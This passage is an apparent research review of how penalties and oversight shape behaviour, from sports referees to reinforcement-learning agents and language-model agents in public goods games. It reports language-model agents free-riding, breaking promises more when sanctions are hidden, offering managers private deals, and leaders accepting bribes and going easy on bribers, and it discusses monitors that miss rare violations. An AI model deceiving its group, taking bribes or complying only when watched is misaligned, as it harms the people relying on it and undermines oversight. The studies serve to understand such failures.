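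Hockey is a useful check because its rules rarely add punishment for repeated fouls. Lopez and Snyder examined 599 playoff games and 450 regular-season games from 2006 to 2012. In the playoffs, the team with more penalties in the first period received fewer than its opponent in the second period 46% of the time, and more 26% of the time. In the deciding seventh game of a playoff series, the figures were 58% and 5%. In 19 of the 25 playoff overtimes with at least two penalties, the team penalized first got the second opportunity to play with an extra player.

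Lopez and Snyder argue that the referees, not the players, were responsible. They found almost no correlation between a team's penalties in one period and its penalties in the next, and inferred that teams don't become more careful after being penalised. But they could measure only called penalties. The correlation would look the same if a team fouled less while referees grew stricter towards it, or fouled more while referees grew more lenient.

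Referees who even up foul calls favor the rougher team. Suppose one team commits 20 fouls, its opponent commits 10, and the referee calls 15 in total.

| Policy | Calls on the rough team | Calls on the clean team | Detection rate, rough team | Detection rate, clean team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same standard for both | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Evening up | 8 | 7 | 40% | 70% |

If the referee applies the same standard to both teams, the rough team's ten additional fouls lead to five additional calls. If the referee evens up the calls, those fouls lead to only one. The referee then appears balanced because the totals are similar, but is enforcing the rules much less consistently. A platform that tried to remove similar numbers of posts from two competing firms would likewise be lenient towards the less honest firm.

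Some evidence links early penalties to later success. In playoff games that were tied after the first period, Lopez and Snyder found that the team with more penalties had about 20% higher odds of winning, but they found no significant effect in the regular season. In *The impact of make-up calls is probably bigger than you think*, Lopez compared evenly matched home teams in tied games. Those with two more first-period penalties than their opponents were 7 or 8 percentage points more likely to win than those with two fewer. Later calls in the team's favor may explain the advantage, but rough play might also help a team win by intimidating its opponents.

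Anderson and Pierce argue that evening up gives teams an incentive to play more roughly. Anderson told the Honolulu Advertiser that the study grew partly out of a coach's remark that a team can push and grab all game and finish with only one or two more fouls, because officials "kind of get tired of calling it". But the study measured only how officials responded to the foul count, not whether teams had noticed the pattern and become more aggressive.

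### Lenience towards familiar teams

Referees also seem to become more lenient towards teams they know. Northeastern University's *NHL referees don't hate your favorite team* describes a study by Imke Reimers and colleagues of NHL regular-season games from 1996 to 2015. Each additional season of experience with a team reduced the penalties a referee gave it by 0.97 minutes a game, or about 40 minor penalties over an 82-game season. Each additional season of general experience reduced them by only 0.07 minutes.

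The researchers describe this as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to protect the interests of those it regulates. The teams may instead have learned what each referee will tolerate and so commit fewer of the fouls that referee calls. Penalty records can't distinguish the two explanations. Either way, a team benefits from playing under a referee it knows, and teams with fewer penalties are more likely to win. Rotating overseers among the agents they monitor could limit this advantage.

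Referees can also treat players unequally for reasons unrelated to conduct or experience. *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees* (Price and Wolfers, 2007) found that referees favored players of their own race when calling fouls, enough to affect which team won.

### Does early leniency lead to more fouls later?

Few studies have tested this question directly. Lopez and Snyder say that inconsistent calls increase the incentives for retaliation and dangerous play, but they did not test this claim. The football and basketball studies focused on how calls changed and did not track what players did after an official let a foul pass.

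Comparing games with many early penalties to games with few doesn't show how a referee's leniency affects later fouls. A game may have few early penalties because the referee is lenient or because the teams are playing cleanly, and clean teams would probably commit fewer fouls later as well. A better test would measure each referee's strictness from other games, compare games assigned to strict and lenient referees, and have observers count all fouls on video, including uncalled ones. The evidence on retaliation is less direct, but it shows how players behave when they enforce the rules themselves.

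### Fighting as enforcement in hockey

The NHL sends players who fight off the ice for five minutes but does not normally eject them. Its commissioner, Gary Bettman, told the Canadian Parliament in 2019 that fighting deters worse violence. Betz (2022) tested this claim in *Tooth for a tooth*, using every regular-season penalty from 2010–11 to 2018–19 and separating violent fouls, such as elbowing, from tactical ones, such as tripping.

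Fights fell from 0.52 to 0.18 a game over the period, and minor penalties for violent fouls fell by 25%, compared with 12% for tactical fouls. Officiating also became stricter, so the drop in penalties for violent fouls probably reflects a real drop in violence. If fighting deterred violence, violent fouls should have increased as fights became rarer. Teams that fought more also had more violent fouls committed against them.

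In the 2,842 games that included a fight, violent minor penalties rose from 0.035 a minute before the first fight to 0.058 a minute afterwards, or from 2.1 to 3.5 per 60 minutes. This is the opposite of what the deterrence argument predicts, but it doesn't prove that fights cause violence, because a game that is already getting out of hand may produce both a fight and more fouls.

Betz ran two further tests for deterrence. In the first, a fight between two teams was followed by about 0.1 fewer violent minor penalties in their next game, a difference that could be due to chance. The second compared games with and without four well-known fighters who missed part of a season through injury or suspension. Opponents did not commit significantly more or fewer violent fouls when the fighter was absent. Each comparison covered only 82 games, so it could have missed a small effect.

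In an earlier study, Gregory DeAngelo, Brad Humphreys and Imke Reimers found that body checking fell immediately after fights, but that fighting had little deterrent effect when officiating was stronger. Together with the decline of goons, this suggests that private retaliation has the most influence where official enforcement is weak, and becomes less useful to teams as referees catch more fouls.

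### Hit batters and baseball's double warning

In baseball, a pitcher can intimidate or injure a batter by throwing the ball at him. The batter's team may retaliate by throwing at the pitcher or his teammates. In 1973 the American League began letting a specialist, the designated hitter, bat in the pitcher's place, while pitchers in the National League still had to bat. American League pitchers therefore no longer risked being hit themselves. Over the next two decades, they hit roughly 10 to 15% more batters than National League pitchers did.

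Economists have disagreed about whether the lack of direct retaliation caused the difference. Levitt pointed out that designated hitters are much better batters than pitchers, so an opponent gains more by hitting them. Pitchers also made up only about 2% of all batters hit from 1993 to 1996. Even if all of those hits were retaliation, a pitcher would have been hit in return only once for every fifty batters he hit.

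In *Crime and Punishment in Major League Baseball* (2007), John Charles Bradbury and Douglas Drinen used data on individual turns at bat to account for such differences. They concluded that the deterrent effect of making pitchers bat explained 60 to 80% of the gap between the leagues. Their earlier analysis of whole games put the share at about half. They also found that a pitcher was four times as likely to be hit if an opposing player had been hit in the previous half-inning. Retaliation can therefore be rare overall but still a real risk for a pitcher who has just hit someone. Unlike the hockey results, this is evidence that the threat of retaliation deters some offences, although retaliation also adds to the number of batters hit.

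In 1994 both leagues adopted a double-warning rule to stop these exchanges. If an umpire believes a pitcher has hit a batter deliberately, the umpire can warn both teams. The next pitcher to do it is ejected immediately, along with his manager. The rule doesn't seem to have reduced the number of hit batters, which rose sharply in both leagues in the 1990s. The National League's rate overtook the American League's in several seasons.

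Under the rule, the first pitcher to hit a batter receives only a warning, but the opposing team loses a pitcher and its manager if it retaliates. Bradbury and Drinen argue that this let each game's first offender hit a batter without punishment. The rule gave National League pitchers, who had previously had to fear retaliation when they came to bat, the same protection as American League pitchers.

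It is hard to blame the rule for the whole increase, because hit batters had already begun to rise in 1993, a year before the rule took effect, when the National League added two teams. Expansion brought in less experienced pitchers, who hit more batters by accident. The league totals therefore can't show how many batters would have been hit without the rule.

A rule like this could also stop feuds while increasing the total number of offences. Suppose that in every 100 games, pitchers start 10 exchanges with a deliberate hit, and half of those provoke one hit in return, for a total of 15 hit batters. If the double warning prevented all retaliation but the free hit encouraged pitchers to start 18 exchanges, there would be no escalation, but the total would rise to 18. The rule allows an umpire to eject the first pitcher instead of warning both teams. That would remove the free hit, but it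 would make it more harmful to mistake an accident for a deliberate hit.

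## Learning agents in simulated social dilemmas with punishment

In a simulation, researchers can record every violation, including unpunished ones, whereas sports records leave out the fouls that officials miss. Researchers can also rerun the same contest with a different penalty. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once by trial and error, each adjusting to its own reward. The agents start by acting randomly, so they have to learn both to obey a rule and to enforce it.

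### How a penalty changes a learning agent

Many of these experiments use grid worlds, simple maps on which agents move one square at a time. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses a harvesting game in which an agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks. Apples regrow at a rate that depends on how many unpicked ones remain nearby, so each agent gains by picking one more, but all of them lose if they strip the patch. In cleaning games, apples grow only if somebody removes waste. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version in which an agent loses 1 point for cleaning, while any agent can eat the resulting apples. An agent can also fire a penalty beam, losing 1 point itself and taking 50 from the agent it hits.

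Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a typical learning method. Each agent has a neural network that estimates the long-run value of eight possible actions, given what the agent can see. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random. It then corrects its estimate for the action it took:

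new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate at the next step − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and training runs for 40 million steps. A penalty lowers the reward in the formula, which reduces the estimate for the action that preceded it.

Rare penalties are hard to learn from, even when they are large. Suppose picking a forbidden apple gains 1 point, the average penalty is 2 points, the learning rate is 0.1, and later rewards are ignored. If the penalty is 4 points half the time, the agent's estimate of the action's value settles near −1 and the agent complies. If the penalty is 200 points 1% of the time, the agent has a 61% chance of picking 50 forbidden apples without being punished, in which case its estimate will be close to +1. The first penalty then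 cuts the estimate to about −19, and the agent stops, except when it happens to try the action at random. After 29 such tries without a penalty, the estimate is positive again and the agent goes back to breaking the rule. Becker's condition predicts compliance in both cases, because the average penalty is the same.

Delay also weakens a penalty. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Leibo and colleagues used, a 10-point penalty that arrives 100 steps late counts for only 3.7 points at the time of the violation. The agent also takes many other actions in those 100 steps, which makes it harder to learn which action caused the penalty. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

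### Scarcity and aggression

Leibo and colleagues studied when agents learn to attack each other. In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. An agent that is hit twice is removed from the game for a set period. A hit neither adds nor subtracts points, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself for a while.

The agents fired the beam more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. They mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards were more aggressive, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Agents with larger networks were also more aggressive, since aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. The differences between settings appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's use of the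 beam changed later, it almost always increased.

Gathering has no rule for a referee to enforce by removing players, so a longer removal made the beam a better weapon rather than a harsher penalty. A platform that bans agents based on their competitors' reports alone creates a similar incentive, because a harsher ban increases what a rival gains from a false report.

### Why agents learn not to punish

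Giving agents a way to punish often fails to produce cooperation. In the cleaning game, an agent that hits a free-rider loses a point immediately. If the free-rider later cleans more, everyone gets more apples, including agents that never punished. Leaving the punishing to others is called second-order free-riding, and it also caused the norm to collapse in Axelrod's simulations.

Learning agents face a further obstacle because a punished agent changes its policy gradually, over many episodes, while the punisher credits its action only with rewards from the same episode. Unless the target reacts at once, the punisher learns from the reward it loses by punishing but misses most of the benefit.

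In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) tested whether reputation could solve this problem. They ran each experiment 20 times, with five agents playing the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. Depending on the condition, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), a player in another pair (third-party punishment) or both after each round. Cooperating and punishing defectors improved an agent's public reputation, while defecting and punishing cooperators damaged it. In half of the conditions, agents could choose partners by reputation, which might have benefited those that punished defectors.

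An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. If the target had defected, the punisher got some points back. When the punisher got back 7, a net loss of 3, the agents did not learn to punish or cooperate in any condition, even when they could choose partners by reputation. When it got back 12, a net gain of 2, they learned to cooperate in every condition. The target lost 3 points in both cases, so the punisher's incentive made the difference.

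The type of punishment affected how much the agents cooperated and how much they earned:

| Who could punish | Final cooperation | Final total reward | Punishment of cooperators at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | Lowest | Highest | Almost none |
| A third party | Higher | Lower | Some |
| Both | Highest | Lowest | Some |

With direct punishment, agents often punished cooperators during roughly the first 140 episodes. Defection was also common, so they had many chances to practice punishing defectors, and they eventually punished almost nobody else. With third-party punishment, cooperation spread quickly. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors became rare before every agent had learned whom to punish, so some continued to punish cooperators. Allowing both types doubled the opportunities for such mistakes. The system that produced the most compliance also left the groups with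 the lowest rewards, so an overseer that judged them only by compliance would have chosen it.

Direct punishment without partner selection also produced small cycles. As cooperation rose, agents punished less, and free-riding then increased until punishment became profitable again.

A platform could pay agents for reporting violations, but it would have to check the reports. In this simulation, the program had a record of who had defected and paid agents only for punishing defectors. Even with the larger payment, an agent that punished at random would profit only if more than five in six of its targets had defected.

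### Arbitrary rules as practice

Punishment can help agents learn to avoid an act whose harm appears only later. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies this in a group of agents that forage for berries. An earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), describes the design. There are 24 types of berry, each worth 4 points, and one is poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 steps after an agent eats the berry and reduces the value of every later berry to 1 point. By then the agent may have eaten many other berries, so it struggles to learn which one was responsible.

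In one condition, a rule forbade eating the poisonous berry. An agent that ate it appeared in a different color to the other agents, and any of them could then hit it with a beam that took 35 points from it and earned the punisher a net 15. An agent that was hit without having broken the rule also lost 35 points, but the punisher lost 20. A second condition added a rule against eating one harmless berry, with the same penalty, and a third had no rules.

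Agents did better with the rule against the poisonous berry than with no rules, because punishment could come long before the poison took effect. Adding the pointless rule helped them learn faster and more reliably to punish and comply, and improved their results in the middle of training. According to Dasgupta and Musolesi's summary, it also reduced the punishment of innocent agents.

The likely reason is that a second rule gives agents more practice at punishing. Agents have to learn to move and aim before they can punish, and breaking a rule carries no penalty until others punish reliably. If all berries are equally common and agents eat at random, they break a rule with one berry in 24 when there is one rule and one in 12 when there are two, so punishers have twice as many targets. Both violations look the same to a punisher, so practice on one carries over to the other.

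*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) found another benefit of arbitrary rules in a simpler simulation. Groups with many arbitrary rules were less likely to collapse when members wrongly came to believe that few others would punish violations, provided the rules took little effort to follow and enforce. When members often see these rules enforced, they learn that others are still willing to punish. By the same reasoning, an overseer that stops enforcing minor rules may weaken agents' belief that it will enforce the serious ones.

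### Learning a norm from public sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) had agents infer what was forbidden from one another's punishments, whereas Köster and colleagues had built the rules into the environment. In one game, berries grew faster if most were the same color, so agents did best by all planting one color. In the other, they had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean. In both, each agent also preferred to let others do the work.

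All the agents could read a shared record of every chance one agent had to punish another and whether it did. Each agent used the record to train a classifier network to predict whether the group would punish a given act. The agent then earned a small bonus for punishing acts its classifier predicted the group would punish, and lost twice as much for punishing anything else. The bonus gave the agents a built-in motive to punish, much as anger does for people.

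Every unused opportunity to punish was recorded as approval. If agents repeatedly left a violation unpunished, the classifiers learned to treat it as acceptable, so leniency could change the norm in this system.

Agents with classifiers coordinated better and earned more than agents without them. They punished about as often in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so Vinitsky and colleagues attribute the improvement to how agents used their punishments. This is some evidence that more consistent punishment helps even when the amount of punishment doesn't fall. But some groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent preferred, so consistency didn't guarantee a good norm.

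The benefit depended on stopping the classifiers' training after 50 million steps. When the classifiers kept learning in the cleaning game, the group's reward rose sharply and then quickly declined. Free-riding may have become so rare that the classifiers saw no new examples and stopped flagging it, which allowed it to return. Or agents may still have been hitting cooperators by accident, and the classifiers learned to recommend hitting them. Vinitsky and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right. The first resembles the late collapse in Galan and Izquierdo's simulations, where the norm also weakened because violations had become rare. An automated monitor that trains only on recent cases might have the same problem, which its developers could reduce by keeping old violations in the training data.

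Making sanctions public also helped. Agents that learned only from punishments they had observed themselves did worse than agents with the shared record, but still better than agents without classifiers. The record showed what the punisher had seen at the time, whereas Ye and Steinhardt's marketing agents see only a list of who has been banned.

### How large a penalty learners need

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) avoids second-order free-riding by not letting agents learn whether to punish. Each agent first trains a detector to identify which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward. A fixed formula then sets the fine according to how harmful the action is, and makes punishment less frequent if earlier fines haven't reduced defection. The agent learns only how to play the game, so it can't learn to increase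 its reward by no longer punishing. In a real market, however, an operator could remove the formula and let other firms' agents pay for enforcement.

The researchers tested different fines in a public goods game with five players, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 3. A player that contributes gets back 0.6, so withholding gains 0.4. If each of the other four players imposes a fine of δ, withholding stops paying when

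4 × δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1

In training, agents cooperated fully at fines of 0.3 or more, however much payoff the punisher gave up to punish (the researchers tested up to 1.4). At a fine of 0.2, they did so only if the punisher gave up 0.4 or less. Four fines of 0.2 total 0.8, twice the gain from withholding, so a penalty that is large enough in theory can still be too small for agents that learn from experience.

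Tang and colleagues also tested the method in four grid worlds. In one, clearing a pile of snow gives all four agents 6 points but takes 4 points from the agent that clears it. The table shows the group's total reward, averaged over five training runs, for the full method and for two altered versions.

| Game | Full method | Untrained detector | Always punishes detected defection |
|---|---|---|---|
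| Collecting coins | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Clearing snow | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Hunting | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

An untrained detector, which selects acts for punishment regardless of the harm they do, removed most or all of the benefit. Always punishing detected defection made almost no difference, because agents soon stopped defecting and there was little left to punish. In these games, punishing the right acts mattered much more than adjusting how often to punish.

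The comparison methods were mostly existing learning algorithms with a punishment action added, and most failed to produce full cooperation. One, which has agents share rewards, did well in three of the grid worlds but poorly in foraging. Another, like Vinitsky and colleagues' method, rewards agents for punishing in line with the group. Such a reward can lead to far too much punishment. In the coin game, both agents trained with this method ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

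The adaptive formula mattered more against opponents programmed to always defect. It gradually stopped punishing them, which saves the punisher money but makes enforcement most lenient towards agents that ignore penalties. The learning opponents in the experiment became more cooperative, but an opponent that could foresee the formula's response might keep defecting until the fines stopped.

In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman varied the fines imposed on agents that share a resource. The five agents can together take up to 7,500 units a round, but the resource can regrow by at most 3,750. A central regulator, which is also a learning agent, sets a consumption limit and fines agents that exceed it. The researchers multiplied the fine by 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 and ran each version ten times. Groups with the two larger multipliers tended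 to consume more in total by the end of training because they didn't exhaust the resource. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier had no noticeable advantage.

They also varied how often the regulator could revise its rules. Groups did worse with revisions every 200 or 500 steps than with revisions every 50 or 100, perhaps because the resource could collapse before the regulator responded. With revisions every 50 steps, average consumption reached the highest level but then dropped by about a third, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

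Neither study found that larger fines reduced cooperation. But Cheang and colleagues tested no multiplier above 3, so they don't know whether harsher fines would keep helping. The studies also didn't lower the probability of a fixed penalty step by step, or punish some agents more than others for the same act. Both are common forms of leniency, and these simulations are well suited to testing them.

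### Penalising agents and blocking their actions

The largest study, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025), compares penalties with direct changes to an agent's behavior. It tested a system that logs agents' actions, detects rises in violations and estimates which agents are responsible. The system then lowers those agents' rewards for 25 steps. If an agent keeps offending, the system adds a small network to that agent's policy to block rule-breaking actions. It can also restrict communication between agents that appear to be colluding.

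Alqithami used a resource-sharing game, in which taking too much breaks the rule, and a public goods game with a minimum contribution. The simulations covered 324 combinations of the number of agents, the size of the basic fine, how much agents could observe, the share of deliberately hostile agents and a redistribution setting. Nine versions of the system and its competitors each ran 30 times in every combination, for 87,480 runs. The main baseline was a standard learning algorithm with no monitoring system. Its agents already paid a fixed fine for every violation, so the comparison measures what monitoring adds to an automatic penalty.

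The full system reduced violations in 96% of the combinations, by a median of 11.9%, and barely affected the group's total reward. The next table shows the proportion of interactions that broke the rule in the resource-sharing game, with the basic fine at its middle level and no hostile agents.

| Agents | Fixed fine only | Full system | Extra penalties only | Blocking only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
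| 10 | 52.0% | 41.1% | 52.0% | 41.1% |
| 50 | 75.4% | 62.6% | 75.4% | 62.7% |
| 100 | 70.6% | 63.4% | 70.8% | 63.0% |

Blocking accounted for the whole improvement, and the extra penalties achieved almost nothing. A simpler program that blocked every forbidden action reduced violations to zero. The penalties may have failed because 25 steps is a short time in a run of 2,000, so agents may not have learned to connect the lower reward with the violation. Alqithami concludes that local penalties are enough to limit harmful behavior, but these results contradict that conclusion.

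These results therefore support prevention more than deterrence. This system modifies an agent's policy, which a platform usually can't do to another firm's agent, but a platform can refuse a forbidden action.

The system's advantage also shrank as the population grew, from a 21% reduction in violations with 10 agents to 10% with 100 and 1.5% with 500. When 10% of the agents were hostile, the system's top suspect was correct 97% of the time, so identifying the culprits doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty, at least in smaller groups. The system took a median of 71 steps to detect an attack.

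### What these agents lack

Reinforcement-learning agents of this kind start with no knowledge of norms. Köster and colleagues' agents avoid forbidden berries without any concept of a rule. Cheang and colleagues' agents can observe the current limit and the size of the fine, but only as numbers, which don't affect their choices until they have exceeded limits and paid fines. By contrast, people in Fehr and Gächter's experiments contributed more as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had used it.

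A language model has learned about laws, fines and cheating from text, and it can read a threat in its instructions, so it may comply with a rule it has never broken. An operator can also tell it to report violations. These simulations therefore probably underestimate the effect of announcing a penalty and overestimate how long agents need to learn whom to punish.

These simulations may also overestimate how much agents learn from penalties after deployment. Each penalty can alter a simulated agent's policy, whereas a deployed language model's parameters usually stay the same. Rare and delayed penalties are hard to learn from, but this problem applies more directly to language models during reinforcement learning. If the training process detects only one violation in a hundred, the model may learn to break a rule that it can describe correctly.

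## Language models in economic games with sanctions

A language model can play a public goods game once given the rules, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent needs millions of practice steps. Researchers give each agent a prompt with the rules and the results of recent rounds, then ask how much it will contribute and whom it will punish. This makes it cheap to repeat the human experiments with language models. But small changes to the prompt can alter the results, and a model's training data may include descriptions of the original experiment.

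### Choosing whether to play under sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models choose between a group whose members can reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions, as Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had done with people. Seven agents played 15 rounds, with the same endowments and multiplier as in the human experiment. The agents could not talk to one another, and the prompt did not give them a goal. The researchers ran each model five times, except o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini, which they ran once each.

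They compared four conventional models with OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. In the table, free-riding means contributing at most 5 of 20 tokens.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
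| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

The conventional models cooperated with very little punishment. People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while GPT-4o hardly punished at all. The mere possibility of punishment may have kept these agents contributing, but GPT-4o-mini contributed about 15 tokens on average even though it spent two fifths of its rounds in the group where nobody could punish it.

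The worst free-rider, o1-mini, mostly chose the group without sanctions. In one explanation, it reasoned that this group had no means of enforcing cooperation, so contributing nothing would earn it the most. GPT-4o classified the agents' explanations. Agents whose cooperation declined appealed to the Nash equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than agents whose cooperation grew, and used cooperative arguments 63 points less often. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The agents' explanations may not reveal what caused their choices.

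Because o1-mini avoided the group with sanctions, its free-riding is weak evidence about whether penalties would deter it. The other reasoning models also differed from one another. At its medium setting, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode. At its high setting, it punished more, and its agents earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

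### Peer punishment without a gain

Teo also had six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model play a version of the public goods game with punishment, following the rules of the 16-city study. The option to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens in the human data Teo used for comparison, but lowered them slightly in every size of the model.

| Parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
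|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors more than low ones, while the largest model punished low contributors more. Revenge doesn't explain this pattern, though it probably explains much of the antisocial punishment among people. Agents that had received more punishment in one round did not punish more in the next, and two of the three models already targeted high contributors in round one. Some of the models may have misunderstood the task and matched larger contributions with larger numbers of points. Teo considers the pattern too unstable for firm conclusions.

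The experiment may also not have tested deterrence. None of the contribution prompts that Teo reproduces mentions that players can punish each other. If the agents saw only these prompts when they decided how much to contribute, they could have noticed a penalty only as an unexplained fall in their earnings. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, by contrast, knew about the punishment stage in advance.

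Other models have also responded differently from people. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game on open-weight models from several families. The punishment option lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) found that costly punishment affected cooperation differently in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

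### A manager who can punish

Seyedin and colleagues instead gave a manager the power to punish. Their groups of five agents played for 20 rounds. Only the manager saw each agent's contribution, and it had a budget for rewards as well as punishments. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus.

In the first experiment, the agents had no manager and could not communicate. Grok cooperated 16% of the time and Qwen never did. With a manager, Grok's rate rose to 100% and Qwen's to between 56% and 76%, depending on whether the manager was permanent, elected or rotating. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement gets defectors to cooperate.

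However, the agents in the managed groups could also talk to one another. A separate experiment, again without a manager, shows what talking does by itself:

| Model | Silent, first experiment | Silent, second experiment | Talking, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Gemini | 96% | 55.5% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 64% | 97% | 100% |
| Grok | 16% | 4.5% | 95% |
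| Qwen | 0% | 0% | 62% |

Communication alone brought Grok to 95% and Qwen to 62%. Adding the manager therefore raised Grok's result by about 5 points and changed Qwen's by somewhere between −6 and +14 points. Most of the improvement credited to enforcement could have come from communication. Communication also mattered more than any other feature in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment with people.

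The two silent columns cover the same conditions, yet Gemini's rate differs between them by about 40 points and DeepSeek's by 33. Seyedin and colleagues ran most conditions five times and some only two or three, and they report no measure of variance. Differences of a few points between their conditions are therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

The measure also counts any contribution above zero as cooperation, so a group in which every agent gave one token each round would score 100%. Claude scored 100% in the first experiment by contributing half its tokens, and Qwen scored 62% with an average contribution of 5.7 out of 20.

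Adding a manager did not consistently reduce how often Qwen agents broke their promises. A promise counted as broken when an agent's contribution differed from what it had announced by more than 5 tokens or 25%. By this measure, Qwen agents broke 13 to 33% of their promises under a manager, compared with 20% when they could talk freely without one. An overseer that checks only contributions would miss these broken promises.

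Qwen workers cooperated more under a manager from another model family. When Claude, Grok or GPT-4o managed four Qwen workers, the cooperation rate was 91 to 95%. The researchers ran each pairing only twice and recorded no punishments or rewards in these runs. The workers may have responded to the threat of punishment or to the managers' messages.

Seyedin and colleagues also tested mixed groups, and the results offer some evidence on norm erosion. Each group had five agents, each from a different one of the six model families. With an elected manager, all six possible combinations reached 99 to 100% cooperation. Without a manager, the group that excluded Qwen still reached 99.5%, while the five that included it fell to between 80.5 and 90%. Wherever Qwen and Grok played together without a manager, both drifted towards contributing nothing by round 20.

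Free-riding doesn't seem to have spread much beyond Qwen and Grok. If those two had never contributed, they alone would have lowered the cooperation rate to 60%, so most of the other agents must have kept contributing something. The cooperation rate doesn't measure how many tokens they gave, so they may still have given fewer. In a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent, Qwen contributed nearly everything for all 20 rounds. These results come from only two runs per group.

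### Who sees the punishments

In another experiment, Seyedin and colleagues varied how much the agents learned about the manager's decisions. Under open punishment, everyone saw who had lost tokens and why. Under hidden punishment, only the target did. Under anonymous punishment, the target saw the loss but not who imposed it or why. The table shows the share of promises that agents broke, where reported.

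| Model | Open | Hidden | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | – | 2.4% |
| Grok | 0.0% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| Gemini | 4.2% | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen | 21.4% | – | 21.7% |

Four of the six models broke more promises when fewer agents could see the punishments. But five runs with five agents and 20 rounds produce at most 500 promises, so Claude's 2% is at most ten messages. An increase is plausible, since agents that never see a sanction or the reason for it have less to learn from, but its size is uncertain.

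Publicity can also backfire if it reveals that the overseer is lenient. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games in which one of five agents served as leader for 15 rounds and could fine the others. In some games, members could offer the leader a private payment with a note attached. The leader could accept the payment and still fine the member.

Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna imposed smaller fines on free-riders who offered them bribes, even when their instructions put the group's earnings first. Leaders running on Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely received such offers, but they set fines so badly that the punishments wiped out much of the gain from cooperation.

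Baltaji and Varshney then showed all the agents a record of past contributions, offers to the leader and fines. This had mixed effects on contributions. But when one member always free-rode and offered the leader a minimal bribe, publishing the record significantly reduced the group's earnings, probably because honest members could see the free-rider bribing the leader to avoid punishment. A public record of enforcement may encourage compliance when it shows violators being punished and discourage it when it shows them escaping punishment.

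Elections did little to correct bad managers in Seyedin and colleagues' game. Groups whose agents all ran the same model kept their first elected manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48. Claude and Qwen offered other agents private deals even when the manager was unpaid, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began to do so when the job paid 5 tokens a round. A manager who owes favors to its voters has a reason to be lenient towards them, but the researchers did not measure whether managers punished their supporters less.

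### Contracts, mediators and reputations

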